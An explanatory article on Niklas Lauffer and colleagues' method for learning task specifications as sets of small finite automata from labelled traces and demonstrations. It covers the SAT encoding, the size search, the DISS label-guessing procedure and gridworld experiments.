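# Niklas Lauffer's Work on Learning Task Specifications as Finite Automata from Demonstrations

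## What a task specification is, and why one would learn it

Learning a task specification means working out, from records of behaviour, a formal rule that separates doing a task from failing to do it. Niklas Lauffer and four co-authors at the University of California, Berkeley, studied a version of this problem in which the rule consists of finite automata, simple machines that read a sequence of events and accept or reject it. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya et al., 2022) presents an algorithm that takes sequences marked as successes or failures and finds several small automata, all of which must accept a sequence for the task to count as done. Lauffer and his co-authors then built the algorithm into an existing method that infers a task from an agent's unmarked attempts at it. Lauffer later co-wrote papers on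 training agents to carry out tasks written in this form. The 2022 paper places the work in grammatical inference, the study of learning formal languages from data, and makes no claim about AI alignment.

Lauffer finished a PhD in computer science at Berkeley in 2026 under Stuart Russell and Sanjit Seshia and was due to join Google DeepMind as a research scientist, according to the graduate list of Berkeley's AI laboratory, BAIR (2026). Automata are a sideline in this research, as most of the papers on Lauffer's *Publications* page concern learning among several agents or, more recently, agents built on language models.

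### A task as an automaton

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) opens with the example of a robot on a grid of coloured tiles that has to recharge and must keep off the lava. To specify this task, one first fixes an alphabet, the finite set of events that the specification can mention. Here, "touched lava", "reached charger" and "plain floor" are enough. A trace is a finite sequence of these events that records what happened in one episode. A labelling function produces the events by mapping each state of the environment, such as the robot's position, to a member of the alphabet.

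A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states, one of which is the start, and a fixed rule for which state comes next after each event. Some states are accepting. The automaton accepts a trace if it stands in an accepting state when the trace ends, and otherwise rejects it. Three states suffice for "reach the charger, never touch lava":

| State | after "touched lava" | after "reached charger" | after "plain floor" | Accepting |
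|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching (start) | Burnt | Charged | Searching | no |
| Charged | Burnt | Charged | Charged | yes |
| Burnt | Burnt | Burnt | Burnt | no |

On the trace "plain floor, reached charger, plain floor", the automaton stays in Searching, moves to Charged, and stays there, so it accepts the trace. On "reached charger, touched lava, reached charger", it moves to Charged and then to Burnt. It stays in Burnt after the second visit to the charger because no event leads out of that state, so it rejects the trace. It also rejects "plain floor, plain floor" because the robot has not charged yet, but a longer trace with the same beginning could still be accepted.

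A DFA is a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F), where Q is the set of states, Σ is the alphabet of events, δ is a transition function that maps a state and an event to a state, q₀ is the start state, and F is the set of accepting states. Applying δ one event at a time extends it to a function δ* on whole traces, and the DFA accepts a trace x exactly when δ*(q₀, x) is in F. The DFA's language is the set of all traces it accepts. For the robot this set is infinite, since the robot may move over plain floor for any number of steps, but a table of three rows is enough to define it. A task specification formally states which traces count as doing the task, so a DFA can serve as one.

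The states are the automaton's memory. "Charged" stands for every history in which the robot has found a charger and has never touched lava. These histories are interchangeable because, after any of them, whether the robot completes the task depends only on what happens next. *Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022), a Berkeley dissertation on this line of research, recalls the standard result that each language accepted by some DFA has exactly one smallest DFA, apart from the names of the states, with one state for each group of interchangeable histories. A task that requires the robot to visit the charger exactly as often as it touches water, with no limit on the number of visits, would need infinitely many states, so no DFA can express it.

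### Labelled examples and demonstrations

A labelled example is a trace marked positive if the task was done and negative if it was not. A DFA is consistent with a set of labelled examples when it accepts all the positive ones and rejects all the negative ones.

A demonstration records an agent trying to do the task. It isn't labeled as a positive or negative example, and one can't safely assume it is positive. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) show a robot on a windy grid that is trying to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones. The wind pushes it off course and the attempt fails. An observer who sees both the moves the robot chose and the path it took can still guess the task fairly well. A demonstration may also stop before the task is finished. In the 2021 paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the robot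 slips into water, detours to a drying tile and continues downwards, but the record ends before it reaches any charger.

If we know which actions were open to the agent and how likely the wind was to interfere, a detour in such a record is evidence about the agent's task, because an agent with a simpler task would have had no reason to make it. A labelled string of events alone carries no information of this sort. But learning from these records requires a model of the environment and an assumption about how competently the agent pursues its task, neither of which is needed to learn from labelled examples.

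### Rewards, temporal logic and automata

Most work on learning from behaviour represents tasks as rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that lists an environment's states, the available actions and the probability of each outcome. The agent learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The reward is usually a number that depends on the current state or step, not on what came before.

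In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) argue against such rewards by adding a rule that the charging robot, if it has stepped in water, must dry off on a brown tile before it charges. Charging is then right for a dry robot and wrong for a wet one, so no single reward for the charging tile can be correct for both. Two bits of memory fix this, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has ever charged while wet. A designer who knows the rule can add those bits to the state, but someone trying to infer the rule does not know which bits to add. Adding the entire history instead makes the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

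In their other example, a learned reward stops working when the surroundings change. They dropped the water rule, learned a reward from demonstrations by a standard method, and checked that an agent maximizing it avoided the lava and reached a charger. When they removed one charging tile and changed nothing else, the reward-maximizing path ran through the lava. This happened because of discounting. The agent multiplied reward by 0.69 for every step of delay, so a charger ten steps away was worth less than a sixth of one five steps away. With the convenient charger gone, the benefit of a shortcut across lava to another one could outweigh the penalty for touching it. The learned reward had made the agent avoid lava only on the original map. The example is a single small grid, so it shows that the failure can occur but not how common it is. As the authors concede, a different discount factor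 would have prevented it here, though someone would have had to notice the problem and choose the factor by hand. The automaton in the table above needs no such adjustment. Moving a charger changes which routes succeed and how risky they are, but the automaton still rejects any trace that contains lava.

Specifications are also easier to combine than rewards. Adding the rewards for two sub-tasks gives behaviour that depends on their relative scales, so a large enough reward for one can outweigh violating the other. Two specifications combine by requiring a trace to satisfy both. However, a yes-or-no specification only separates acceptable traces from unacceptable ones, so it cannot directly express an aim like "run as fast as possible". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reply that one can often recast such aims, for instance as "win the race", where a constant risk of losing makes speed the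 best policy. That seems right for races, but less obviously right for tasks in which a slightly worse result is still usable.

Temporal logic is an older way of writing yes-or-no specifications. Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so the charging task becomes "always not lava, and eventually charger". On finite traces, it can express strictly fewer tasks than automata can. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) gives "the trace has even length" as a property it cannot express. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024), which Lauffer co-wrote, gives the example of a light switch that the agent must toggle an even number of times. The logic can refer to earlier and later moments in a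 trace, but it cannot track whether the number of toggles is even or odd. A DFA can do this with two states, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, switches state at each toggle, and accepts if it ends in Even.

Few practical tasks depend on parity, and the logic has advantages. Its formulas can be exponentially shorter than the equivalent DFA, and De Giacomo and Vardi suspected that people avoid automata because they find them too procedural and low-level. (They proposed a richer logic that matches automata in expressive power.) Yalcinkaya and colleagues argue instead that anyone who can follow a flow chart can follow a DFA, and that splitting a task into several DFAs removes most of the difference in length. For learning, the better argument for DFAs is probably that their states spell out what the task requires an agent to remember, so recovering the automaton also identifies the relevant history.

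A reward can also depend on an automaton's state, which answers part of this objection well. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a finite-state machine that changes state as events occur and determines which reward applies at each step. In their office example, an agent must bring coffee to a desk without breaking any decorations. The machine stays in one state until the agent picks up coffee, then moves to another and gives a reward of 1 on delivery. Breaking a decoration ends the episode with no reward. This reward depends on history if the state describes only the office, but not if it also includes the machine's state, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms apply. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) still relies on this property.

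Reward machines have the same expressive power as DFAs, so they cannot count without limit, but they can give different rewards for different degrees of success. The reward machine in the coffee example is in effect a DFA that gives a reward of 1 for acceptance. It avoids the lava problem, because an agent that breaks a decoration can never collect the reward afterwards, however the office is rearranged. So the Berkeley objections apply to rewards on single states, and to adding rewards together carelessly, but not to rewards in general. Anyone who wants to infer a reward machine from behaviour still has to find its states, which is the problem Lauffer and colleagues address.

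### Two older problems

Finding an automaton that fits labelled examples is easy if its size does not matter. One can build a DFA that accepts exactly the positive examples, but it will reject every new success. Researchers therefore look for the smallest DFA consistent with the examples, assuming that a short rule that fits the data is more likely to be the real one. Fast algorithms exist for shrinking a known DFA, but this problem is different because the language is unknown and the examples leave most of it undetermined.

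E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that deciding whether a consistent DFA exists within a given number of states is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Pitt and Warmuth showed in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (1993) that finding a fairly small DFA is also hard. If the smallest consistent DFA has *opt* states, then no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee one with fewer than *opt*ᵏ states, for any constant *k*, unless P = NP. For *k* = 3 and a smallest DFA of ten states, that bound is a thousand states. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai strengthened the result in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) by stating the bound in terms of the sample size *n*. They showed that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a DFA within a factor of *n*^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any small positive ε. A guarantee that weak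 would be hardly better than memorizing the data.

These theorems concern the worst case. Pitt and Warmuth also recount that the problem is easy when the examples include every string up to some length, but hard again when even a small fraction of those strings is missing. In practice, people solve moderate instances with greedy methods or with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a Boolean formula can be made true. Lauffer and colleagues use a SAT solver.

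The other precursor is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent was pursuing from its behaviour in an environment. The difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration. The usual remedy is the principle of maximum entropy, which selects, from all the predictions that match the observed statistics (such as the agent's average distance from an obstacle), the one that assumes the least beyond them. This handles noisy and imperfect demonstrators well, but it does not discover what the agent had to remember, so a designer has to supply any relevant features of the history in advance.

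Grammatical inference can discover a task's memory but needs labels, while inverse reinforcement learning needs no labels but must be given the memory. Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte, as a doctoral student of Seshia's, set out to combine them. The 2017 paper scored a pool of candidate specifications by how much more often the demonstrator satisfied each one than random actions would have. That model suited environments with little randomness. On the windy grid, it would discount the possibility of slipping and so fail to predict that the robot would correct its course afterwards. The 2019 paper removed this restriction and kept the computation to polynomial time in the length of the episode. Both methods still needed a way to search the candidates, and there are infinitely many DFAs. Demonstration Informed Specification Search, the 2021 method, handles this by guessing labelled examples that would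 make the demonstrations less surprising and passing them to an ordinary DFA learner. It could identify a task from one or two demonstrations. Its DFA learner returned a single automaton for the whole task, and Lauffer and colleagues replaced it with one that returns several.

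## Describing one task with several small automata

The charging task has two requirements, and each fits in a DFA with two states. One DFA starts in a rejecting state and moves permanently to an accepting state at the first "reached charger". The other starts in an accepting state and moves permanently to a rejecting state at the first "touched lava". A trace completes the task exactly when both DFAs accept it. Lauffer and colleagues call such a set of DFAs a DFA decomposition, and its language is the intersection of its members' languages. They call a single DFA for the whole task monolithic.

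Splitting the charging task does not reduce the number of states, since the monolithic DFA has three and the two small ones have four in total. Splitting helps when parts of a task progress independently. In the 2022 paper's example, an agent must observe one event before a second and, in parallel, a third event before a fourth. A DFA for each ordering needs three states, for neither event seen, the first seen, and both seen in order. A monolithic DFA must record every combination of progress on the two orderings, which takes 3 × 3 = 9 states, the size that Lauffer and colleagues report. Ten such orderings on separate events would need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states in one DFA but only 30 across ten DFAs.

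### What "smallest" means for a set of DFAs

The learning problem starts from a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples and a number *n*. The goal is to find *n* DFAs, listed in order of size with *m*₁ ≤ *m*₂ ≤ … ≤ *m*ₙ states, that meet three conditions:

1. Every DFA accepts every positive example.
2. For each negative example, at least one DFA rejects it.
3. No other set of *n* DFAs that meets the first two conditions dominates this one.

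One decomposition dominates another if none of its DFAs is larger than the other's DFA in the same position and at least one is smaller. With a single DFA (*n* = 1), finding a decomposition that no other dominates means finding the smallest consistent DFA, so the general problem is at least as hard.

With several DFAs, there may be no single smallest solution. Lauffer and colleagues describe two decompositions consistent with the same examples, one with sizes (3, 3) and the other with sizes (2, 4). Neither dominates the other, because the second has a smaller first DFA but a larger second one. The algorithm returns every size combination on the Pareto frontier, which is the set of solutions that no other solution dominates. Among decompositions with the same sizes, the published version prefers the one with the fewest transitions that change state.

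The conference slides by Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, *Learning DFA Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, include a small frontier of this kind. The only positive example is the trace *a*, and the negative ones are the empty trace, *b*, *ba*, *ab* and *aab*. For *n* = 2 the frontier has two members, with sizes (1, 3) and (2, 2). A DFA with one state accepts everything or nothing, so the first member is in effect a single three-state DFA. A pair of sizes (2, 2) that fits the examples is "*a* has occurred" and "*b* has never occurred", a smaller version of the charging task. The definition does not rank either member above the other. Someone who wants the task split into its parts has to choose both *n* and the second member by hand.

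### Colouring a tree of examples

The algorithm extends a method that Heule and Verwer published in 2010 for monolithic DFAs. It turns the examples into a Boolean formula that is satisfiable exactly when DFAs of the requested sizes fit them, then runs a SAT solver on it. Meng, An and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* with the positive examples *aab*, *aaa* and *ab* and the negative examples *b* and *aba*.

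The first step is to arrange the examples in a tree with one node for each distinct prefix. The tree here has eight nodes, including the root, which represents the empty trace. The node *ab* is the end of a positive example and is also on the path to the negative example *aba*.

The second step colours the nodes. A node's colour represents the DFA's state after reading the trace up to that node, so nodes with the same colour merge into one state. A monolithic learner colours the tree once, while the solver for a decomposition colours the same tree once for each DFA. In this solution with two DFAs of two states each, DFA 1 starts in a rejecting state and stays in an accepting state after reading its first *a*. DFA 2 also starts in a rejecting state, but each *a* switches its state and each *b* leads to the accepting state.

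| Node | Label | State of DFA 1 | State of DFA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty trace | none | rejecting | rejecting |
| *a* | none | accepting | accepting |
| *aa* | none | accepting | rejecting |
| *aab* | positive | accepting | accepting |
| *aaa* | positive | accepting | accepting |
| *ab* | positive | accepting | accepting |
| *aba* | negative | accepting | rejecting |
| *b* | negative | rejecting | accepting |

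The formula describes the colourings and the DFAs with three kinds of Boolean variable:

- *x*(*k*, *v*, *i*) is true if node *v* has colour *i* in DFA *k*. Eight nodes, two colours and two DFAs make 32 of these.
- *y*(*k*, *l*, *i*, *j*) is true if DFA *k* moves from state *i* to state *j* on event *l*. There are 16.
- *z*(*k*, *i*) is true if state *i* of DFA *k* is accepting. There are 4.

Most of the rules only ensure that the colours describe valid DFAs. Each node has exactly one colour in each DFA, and each state has exactly one successor for each event. If a node has colour *i*, and the DFA moves from *i* to *j* on event *l*, then the node's child along *l* has colour *j*. Another rule requires every positive example to end in an accepting state of every DFA. Extra constraints fix the order in which a DFA's states are numbered, so that the solver does not search through copies of the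 same DFA with the states renamed.

Two rules differ from the monolithic version. A monolithic DFA must reject every negative example by itself, whereas here one member is enough. Writing *V*₋ for the nodes that end negative examples, the new rule is

⋀ᵥ∈*V*₋ ⋁ₖ ⋀ᵢ (*x*(*k*, *v*, *i*) → ¬*z*(*k*, *i*)).

That is, each such node's colour is a non-accepting state in at least one DFA. The solver can choose a different DFA for each negative example. In the table, DFA 1 rejects *b* and DFA 2 rejects *aba*.

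The other changed rule concerns merging. A positive and a negative example can never end in the same state of a monolithic DFA, but in a decomposition they can if that state is accepting and some other member rejects the negative example. The new rule therefore forbids sharing only in rejecting states. If a negative node has colour *i* in DFA *k* and state *i* is not accepting, no positive node may have that colour in DFA *k*. In DFA 2 of the table, the negative example *b* shares the accepting state with all three positive ones, which the old rule would have forbidden. The new rule is technically redundant because the rule for positive examples already keeps them out of rejecting states, and the encoding that Meng and colleagues developed later omits it.

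The pair in the table is the only one with two states each, which can be checked by hand. DFA 1 is the only two-state DFA that accepts the three positive examples and rejects *b*, and DFA 2 is the only one that accepts them and rejects *aba*. So no single two-state DFA fits all five examples, but a three-state DFA does. It has a rejecting start state 0 and two accepting states, 1 and 2. On *a*, it moves from 0 to 1, stays in 1, and returns from 2 to 0. On *b*, it stays in 0 and moves from 1 to 2, while the examples do not determine where *b* leads from 2. The monolithic DFA therefore needs three states, and the decomposition needs four in total.

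### Searching over sizes

The formula requires the sizes of the DFAs, which are not known in advance, so the algorithm of Lauffer and colleagues tries combinations of sizes in order, starting from (1, …, 1). It takes the next combination from a queue and calls the SAT solver unless a solution already found dominates that combination. If the solver finds a decomposition, the algorithm adds it to the frontier and does not extend that combination further. If not, the algorithm adds to the queue every combination with one more state in one position, keeping the sizes in ascending order.

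For the five examples above and *n* = 2, the search takes four calls. Sizes (1, 1) and (1, 2) fail, so it tries (1, 3) and (2, 2), which both succeed. As on the slides, the frontier contains a monolithic DFA paired with a one-state DFA that adds nothing, and a pair of two-state DFAs that split the task.

The solver guarantees only that the DFAs are consistent with the examples. The search makes them minimal because each step adds one state, so the algorithm reaches every combination of sizes that could dominate (*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ) before it reaches (*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ) itself. A binary search on the number of state-changing transitions then breaks ties between decompositions of the same sizes.

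### Running time

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method on random examples of ordering tasks, using a quad-core machine and a ten-minute limit. With ten examples, half of them positive, it could find up to 11 DFAs for an alphabet of two events and up to 8 for four events. When they fixed the number of DFAs and added examples, it handled 60 examples for four DFAs over two events, and 190 for two DFAs over four events. The monolithic learner was faster, as expected, since it solves an easier problem and has no frontier to explore.

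These limits are generous in two ways. The experiments stopped only when all ten random versions of a test timed out, so a size counts as reached if even one version finished. Also, two events can come in only two orders, so eleven DFAs over two events cannot represent eleven different ordering tasks. The test measures how much work it takes to search for eleven DFAs, but it doesn't show that the method can recover eleven sub-tasks.

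Meng and colleagues later ran the original program on larger sets, with between 5 and 100 examples of each label. Of 1,090 sets over four events, it solved 1,058 when they asked for two DFAs but only 85 when they asked for four. In 981 of the failures, it ran out of memory under their 15-gigabyte limit. Finding eight DFAs over four events had been feasible in 2022 because there were only ten examples.

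The cause is the tree, which has a node for every distinct beginning of every example. The number of colour variables grows with the number of nodes. Meng and colleagues shrink the tree by merging nodes, working from the leaves towards the root. They merge two nodes if the nodes have the same successors and either both end positive examples or both carry no label. In the five-example case, *aab* and *aaa* are both positive and nothing follows either of them, so they can share a node. This removes only one of the eight nodes, but on a benchmark with five events and traces of length ten, merging reduced the tree from 3,369,694 nodes to 443,763.

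A merged node must be allowed more than one colour, because strings that share it, such as *aab* and *aaa*, may lead a DFA to different accepting states. Negative examples have to keep separate nodes because the solver assigns a rejecting DFA to each node. If *b* and *aba* shared a node, the solver could not assign *b* to DFA 1 and *aba* to DFA 2. An existing technique for monolithic DFAs does merge negative nodes, but when Meng and colleagues tried it on decompositions, the solver returned some that were inconsistent with the examples.

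The new program, which uses a partly merged tree, solved all 1,090 sets for four DFAs. On very easy problems, merging takes more time than it saves. For two DFAs over two events, the new program took more than two seconds, while the old one took about half a second. Where both needed at least ten seconds, the new one was between 2.8 and 40.5 times faster. Wherever both succeeded, they produced DFAs of the same sizes, so the new program improves speed and memory use, but the results don't show whether the parts it finds are the right ones.

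### Other ways to choose a split

Meng and colleagues also propose a different criterion, which removes both the frontier and the need to choose *n*. It minimizes the total number of states and breaks ties by choosing the decomposition with the highest entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of all states that belong to DFA *i*. This favors spreading the states evenly over many DFAs. With six states in total, sizes (2, 4) have an entropy of about 0.92, (3, 3) have 1, and (2, 2, 2) have about 1.58, so (2, 2, 2) is preferred. The search raises the total one state at a time and tries the possible divisions in order of entropy.

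Under this criterion, the five examples above get the monolithic DFA with three states. The two ordering tasks would be split, since six states are fewer than nine. A task that really consists of one rule would also be split if writing it as two rules took fewer states. Meng and colleagues suggest that an even distribution may generalize better, but their experiments measure only running time and size. There is no obvious reason why the parts of a real task should be equally complicated.

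Another approach would be to learn a monolithic DFA first and then split it, but splitting is hard in general. In *Deciding DFA-Primality Is NP-Hard* (2026), Spenner proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a DFA's language is the intersection of the languages of DFAs with fewer states. The proof encodes a logical formula as a DFA that can be split exactly when the formula has no solution. The result's practical importance is uncertain because a split counts even if its parts are only one state smaller than the original, and Spenner notes that applications may care more about much smaller parts.

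This difficulty does not arise for some tasks. Berry, Héam and Jecker (2026), in *Decomposition of Automata Recognizing Ideals*, give a polynomial-time decomposition method for languages in which inserting extra events never turns an accepted trace into a rejected one. Tasks that require one event and later another have this property, as does any conjunction of such orderings, so the method can split the nine-state DFA. It does not apply to a task with something to avoid, because inserting a single "touched lava" event can turn an accepted trace into a rejected one.

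Learning a single DFA and then splitting it also preserves any mistakes in that DFA. A learner biased toward small sets of DFAs may classify traces that the examples leave undecided differently from a learner biased toward a small single DFA. Lauffer and colleagues give this difference in bias as a main reason to learn the parts directly, and it changed the result in their gridworld experiment.

### Can people read them?

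The other reason they give is that monolithic DFAs "lack simplicity and interpretability". The 2022 paper supports this with drawings of learned automata, and the nine-state DFA looks more complicated than the pair that replaces it, but the paper includes no experiment with readers.

A small DFA is not necessarily meaningful. DFA 2 in the worked example has only two states, but it requires an even number of *a*s since the last *b*, or an odd number of *a*s if there has been no *b*, which nobody would call a sub-task. The example is an unfair test because it has only five short traces with no evident task behind them, but it shows that a DFA can be the only one of its size to fit the data and still not match anything a person had in mind.

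The closest experiments with people concern temporal logic. In *Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people sets of constraints written in signal temporal logic, a variant for quantities that change over time. Participants judged whether the constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a grid-based game of capture the flag. On average, they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve specifications, which raised their accuracy on valid ones and lowered it on invalid ones. Participants familiar with formal methods were also overconfident. In a follow-up, *Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley and colleagues tried to improve accuracy through active learning, a standard teaching method. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between people who received this training and those who did not.

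Neither experiment used automata, which may well be easier to understand in one respect. A reader can follow one trace through a DFA as through a flow chart, with no nested operators to interpret. But the participants had the harder task of judging whether *everything* a specification permits is acceptable. With a DFA, that means searching the many paths that end in an accepting state for a bad one.

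A decomposition makes part of this checking easier. If one member rejects every trace with lava in it, the whole decomposition does too, and the reader can ignore the other members. A monolithic DFA offers no such shortcut. Confirming that a good trace counts as success is no easier, because the reader must run it through every member. Finding a bad trace that no single member obviously excludes takes as much searching as before, now across several diagrams. Participants in the 2023 experiment also had sets of separate constraints that all had to hold, and many still approved sets that would have failed. A direct test would give some readers the nine-state DFA and others the pair, each with a planted error, and count how many in each group find a trace that the specification wrongly accepts.

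## Inferring the automata from demonstrations

The SAT-based learner needs labelled traces. When only demonstrations are available, Lauffer and colleagues get the labels from Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), a method by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. DISS combines a learner, which turns labelled examples into a candidate task, with a planner, which predicts how an agent with that task would act. DISS does not depend on how the learner or planner works internally, so Lauffer and colleagues could replace the monolithic learner with their own.

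### How DISS guesses labels

DISS repeats five steps:

1. The learner proposes a task consistent with the examples guessed so far. At the start there are none.
2. The planner computes a policy for an agent pursuing that task.
3. DISS measures how surprising the demonstrations would be if the agent had followed this policy.
4. It looks for a path whose relabelling would make the demonstrations less surprising.
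5. It adds that path, with the new label, to the examples and returns to the first step.

The planner follows the principle of maximum causal entropy. It picks the most random policy among those that complete the task with a given probability and whose actions do not depend on future events. A finished path has the value λ if it completes the task and 0 otherwise. Before the end, an action's value *Q* is the expected value of the situation it leads to, and a situation's value is *V* = ln Σ e^*Q*, summed over the available actions. The agent takes each action with probability e^(*Q* − *V*). The number λ represents the agent's rationality. At λ = 0 all finished paths have the same value, and as λ grows the agent comes closer to always taking the best action.

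The surprise of a demonstration is the negative natural logarithm of its probability under this policy. In an invented example, an agent has one step left and two options. Option A completes the proposed task with probability 0.9 and option B with probability 0.6. With λ = 10, the values are 9 and 6, so the agent would choose B only about 5% of the time, and that choice would add about 3 to the surprise. Labelling every path through A as a failure would explain the choice, because a task that ruled out those paths would reduce A's value to 0 and the agent would then choose B more than 99% of the time.

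DISS applies the same reasoning to the robot that slips into water and then detours to a drying tile. If the proposed task is only to reach a charger and avoid lava, it accepts the direct route from the water to the charger, and DISS labels that route as a negative example. The learner must then find a task that rejects charging while wet.

DFAs do not vary smoothly, so DISS has no gradient to follow toward a better one and must calculate which path to label. It arranges the demonstrations in a tree, considers the paths that branch off at each node, and computes how the surprise would change if those paths became slightly more or less valuable. If a lower value would reduce the surprise, DISS picks a branching path that the proposed task accepts and labels it negative. If a higher value would reduce it, DISS picks a rejected path and labels it positive. In most cases, DISS labels routes that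 the agent passed up as negative and outcomes that its chosen action risked as positive. It draws the path from the agent's predicted policy because likely paths affect the surprise most.

A sufficiently complicated task could explain any behaviour, so DISS also penalizes size. It gives each task φ an energy

*U*(φ) = size(φ) + θ × surprise(φ),

where size is the length of the task's encoding and θ sets the weight of the surprise. A task's probability is proportional to e^(−*U*). To take invented numbers with θ = 1, a task of size 30 with surprise 12 has energy 42, and a task of size 36 with surprise 4 has energy 40. The second is e², or about seven times, more probable, although it is larger.

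The labels DISS guesses can be wrong, so it can abandon them. It always accepts a candidate with lower energy and sometimes accepts one with higher energy, though less often as the search goes on. Every ten iterations it returns to an earlier set of examples, usually one that produced a low-energy task. Labels can be wrong when different actions have the same effect. DISS may then count an equivalent action as an option the agent passed up, and so label the agent's own successful path negative. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose treating all actions as equivalent until some candidate task gives them different values.

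### One grid and two demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on the full charging task, in which a robot must reach a charger, avoid lava, and dry off before charging if it has touched water. The robot moves on an 8 × 8 grid, and at each step wind has a 1/32 chance of pushing it down, whatever it tries to do. In one demonstration the robot goes directly to a charger. In the other it slips into water, visits a drying tile and then heads for a charger.

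They set up the problem in two ways. In the harder version, DISS received both demonstrations in full and could propose any DFA over the four tile colours. In the easier version, it received only the second demonstration, which stopped short of the charger, but every candidate task had to require charging and forbid lava.

One baseline enumerated DFAs from the smallest upwards. The other was DISS with the branching point chosen at random. In both versions of the problem, DISS found lower-energy tasks in fewer iterations than either baseline. It needed fewer than six iterations in the easier version. In the harder one, the energy dropped sharply at iteration 15, when DISS discovered that no later event can make up for touching lava. The running times were closer:

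| | DISS | Random branching | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full demonstrations, any DFA | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
| One partial demonstration, two rules known | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prefer to count iterations because computing a policy for each new DFA took most of the time, and the baselines tried more distinct DFAs.

DISS learned the drying rule in both versions, but neither DFA matched the true task on every trace. Most of the errors were about what may happen after a visit to one tile. On this map, with a planning horizon of 15 steps, reaching that tile effectively ended the episode. DFAs that differed on later events therefore predicted the same behaviour, and many had identical energy.

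Lauffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own learner. They let the search randomly raise or lower the number of DFAs, so they didn't have to fix it in advance. The search found three small DFAs, one for each rule. Together they captured the task exactly, whereas the earlier monolithic DFA allowed the robot to visit two kinds of tile in an order that the task forbids. The search needed fewer than 60 guessed examples, well within what the SAT-based learner can handle. The search took about as long as the monolithic version, since guessing the labels still took most of the time.

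The improvement probably came from the learner's preference for small sets of DFAs, not from the demonstrations. If the traces that the monolithic DFA got wrong made no difference to behaviour on this map, the two demonstrations held no evidence about them. The preference gave the right answer for this task, which is a conjunction of three short rules.

The setup also made learning easier. DISS had a complete model of the grid, including the strength of the wind. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues deleted blank tiles from the guessed examples and collapsed repeated colours into one, so that "blue, blue, blank, brown" became "blue, brown". This steers the learner away from DFAs that count steps, but would also hide any rule about how long something takes. They report that the random-branching baseline needed both simplifications, and give no results for DISS without them. Lauffer and colleagues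 do not list these settings again, but describe their experiment as a reproduction of the earlier one. Testing one task on one small, fully known grid shows that the method can work, but not how often it would work on other tasks or maps, or with people as demonstrators.

### Tasks that demonstrations cannot separate

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe a more basic limit. If two tasks lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment, demonstrations from that environment are not enough to distinguish them. For example, a robot on a map without lava behaves the same whether or not its task forbids lava.

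DISS does not stay neutral in such a case. When two tasks have the same surprise, their energies differ only in size, and the smaller task wins. The extended version of the paper by Lauffer and colleagues gives a formula for size, which makes it possible to work out by how much. For a DFA with *m* states, *f* accepting states and *z* transitions that change state, over an alphabet of *s* events, the size is

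3 + 2 ln *m* + 2 ln *s* + (*f* + 1) ln *m* + *z*(ln *s* + 2 ln *m*).

The size of a decomposition is the sum of its members' sizes, minus a correction for information they share. With four events, "reach the charger" has size 11.3, and adding "avoid lava" as a second DFA raises the total to 17.5. On a map without lava, DISS would therefore rate the task without the lava rule about 470 times more probable than the task with it. More demonstrations on that map would not change the ratio, because each would add the same surprise to both tasks.

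Under the same formula, a preference for conjunctions can strongly affect the outcome. "Reach the charger and avoid lava" has size 20.9 when written as a single three-state DFA, so the pair of DFAs is about 31 times more probable before any evidence is considered. This is harmless here because both versions describe the same task, but the preference can also change which task is inferred.

Suppose an agent sees event *a* before *b* and *c* before *d*, on a map where both orderings happen along the natural route. Its task may have required both orderings or at least one of them. As a single DFA, "at least one" has five states and size 49.1, while "both" has nine states and size 83.9, so a monolithic learner would favor "at least one". But as two DFAs of three states each, "both" has size only 28.7, so the decomposition learner would favor "both", and it would take about 20 units of surprise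 to change the result. If either ordering was enough, the decomposition learner would have inferred a requirement that the task didn't have.

Lauffer and colleagues note that their encoding extends easily to unions of DFAs and other Boolean combinations. That would let a learner express "at least one" more simply, but someone would still have to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of combination. They present the preference for conjunctions as useful but do not test it on a task with alternatives.

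### Adding other evidence

People often know part of a task already, and specifying that part can help DISS learn the rest. In the easier version of the grid experiment, charging and lava avoidance were fixed in advance, and DISS found the drying rule from one unfinished demonstration. Fixing the lava rule in advance also avoids the problem of the missing lava, provided that someone thinks to write the rule down.

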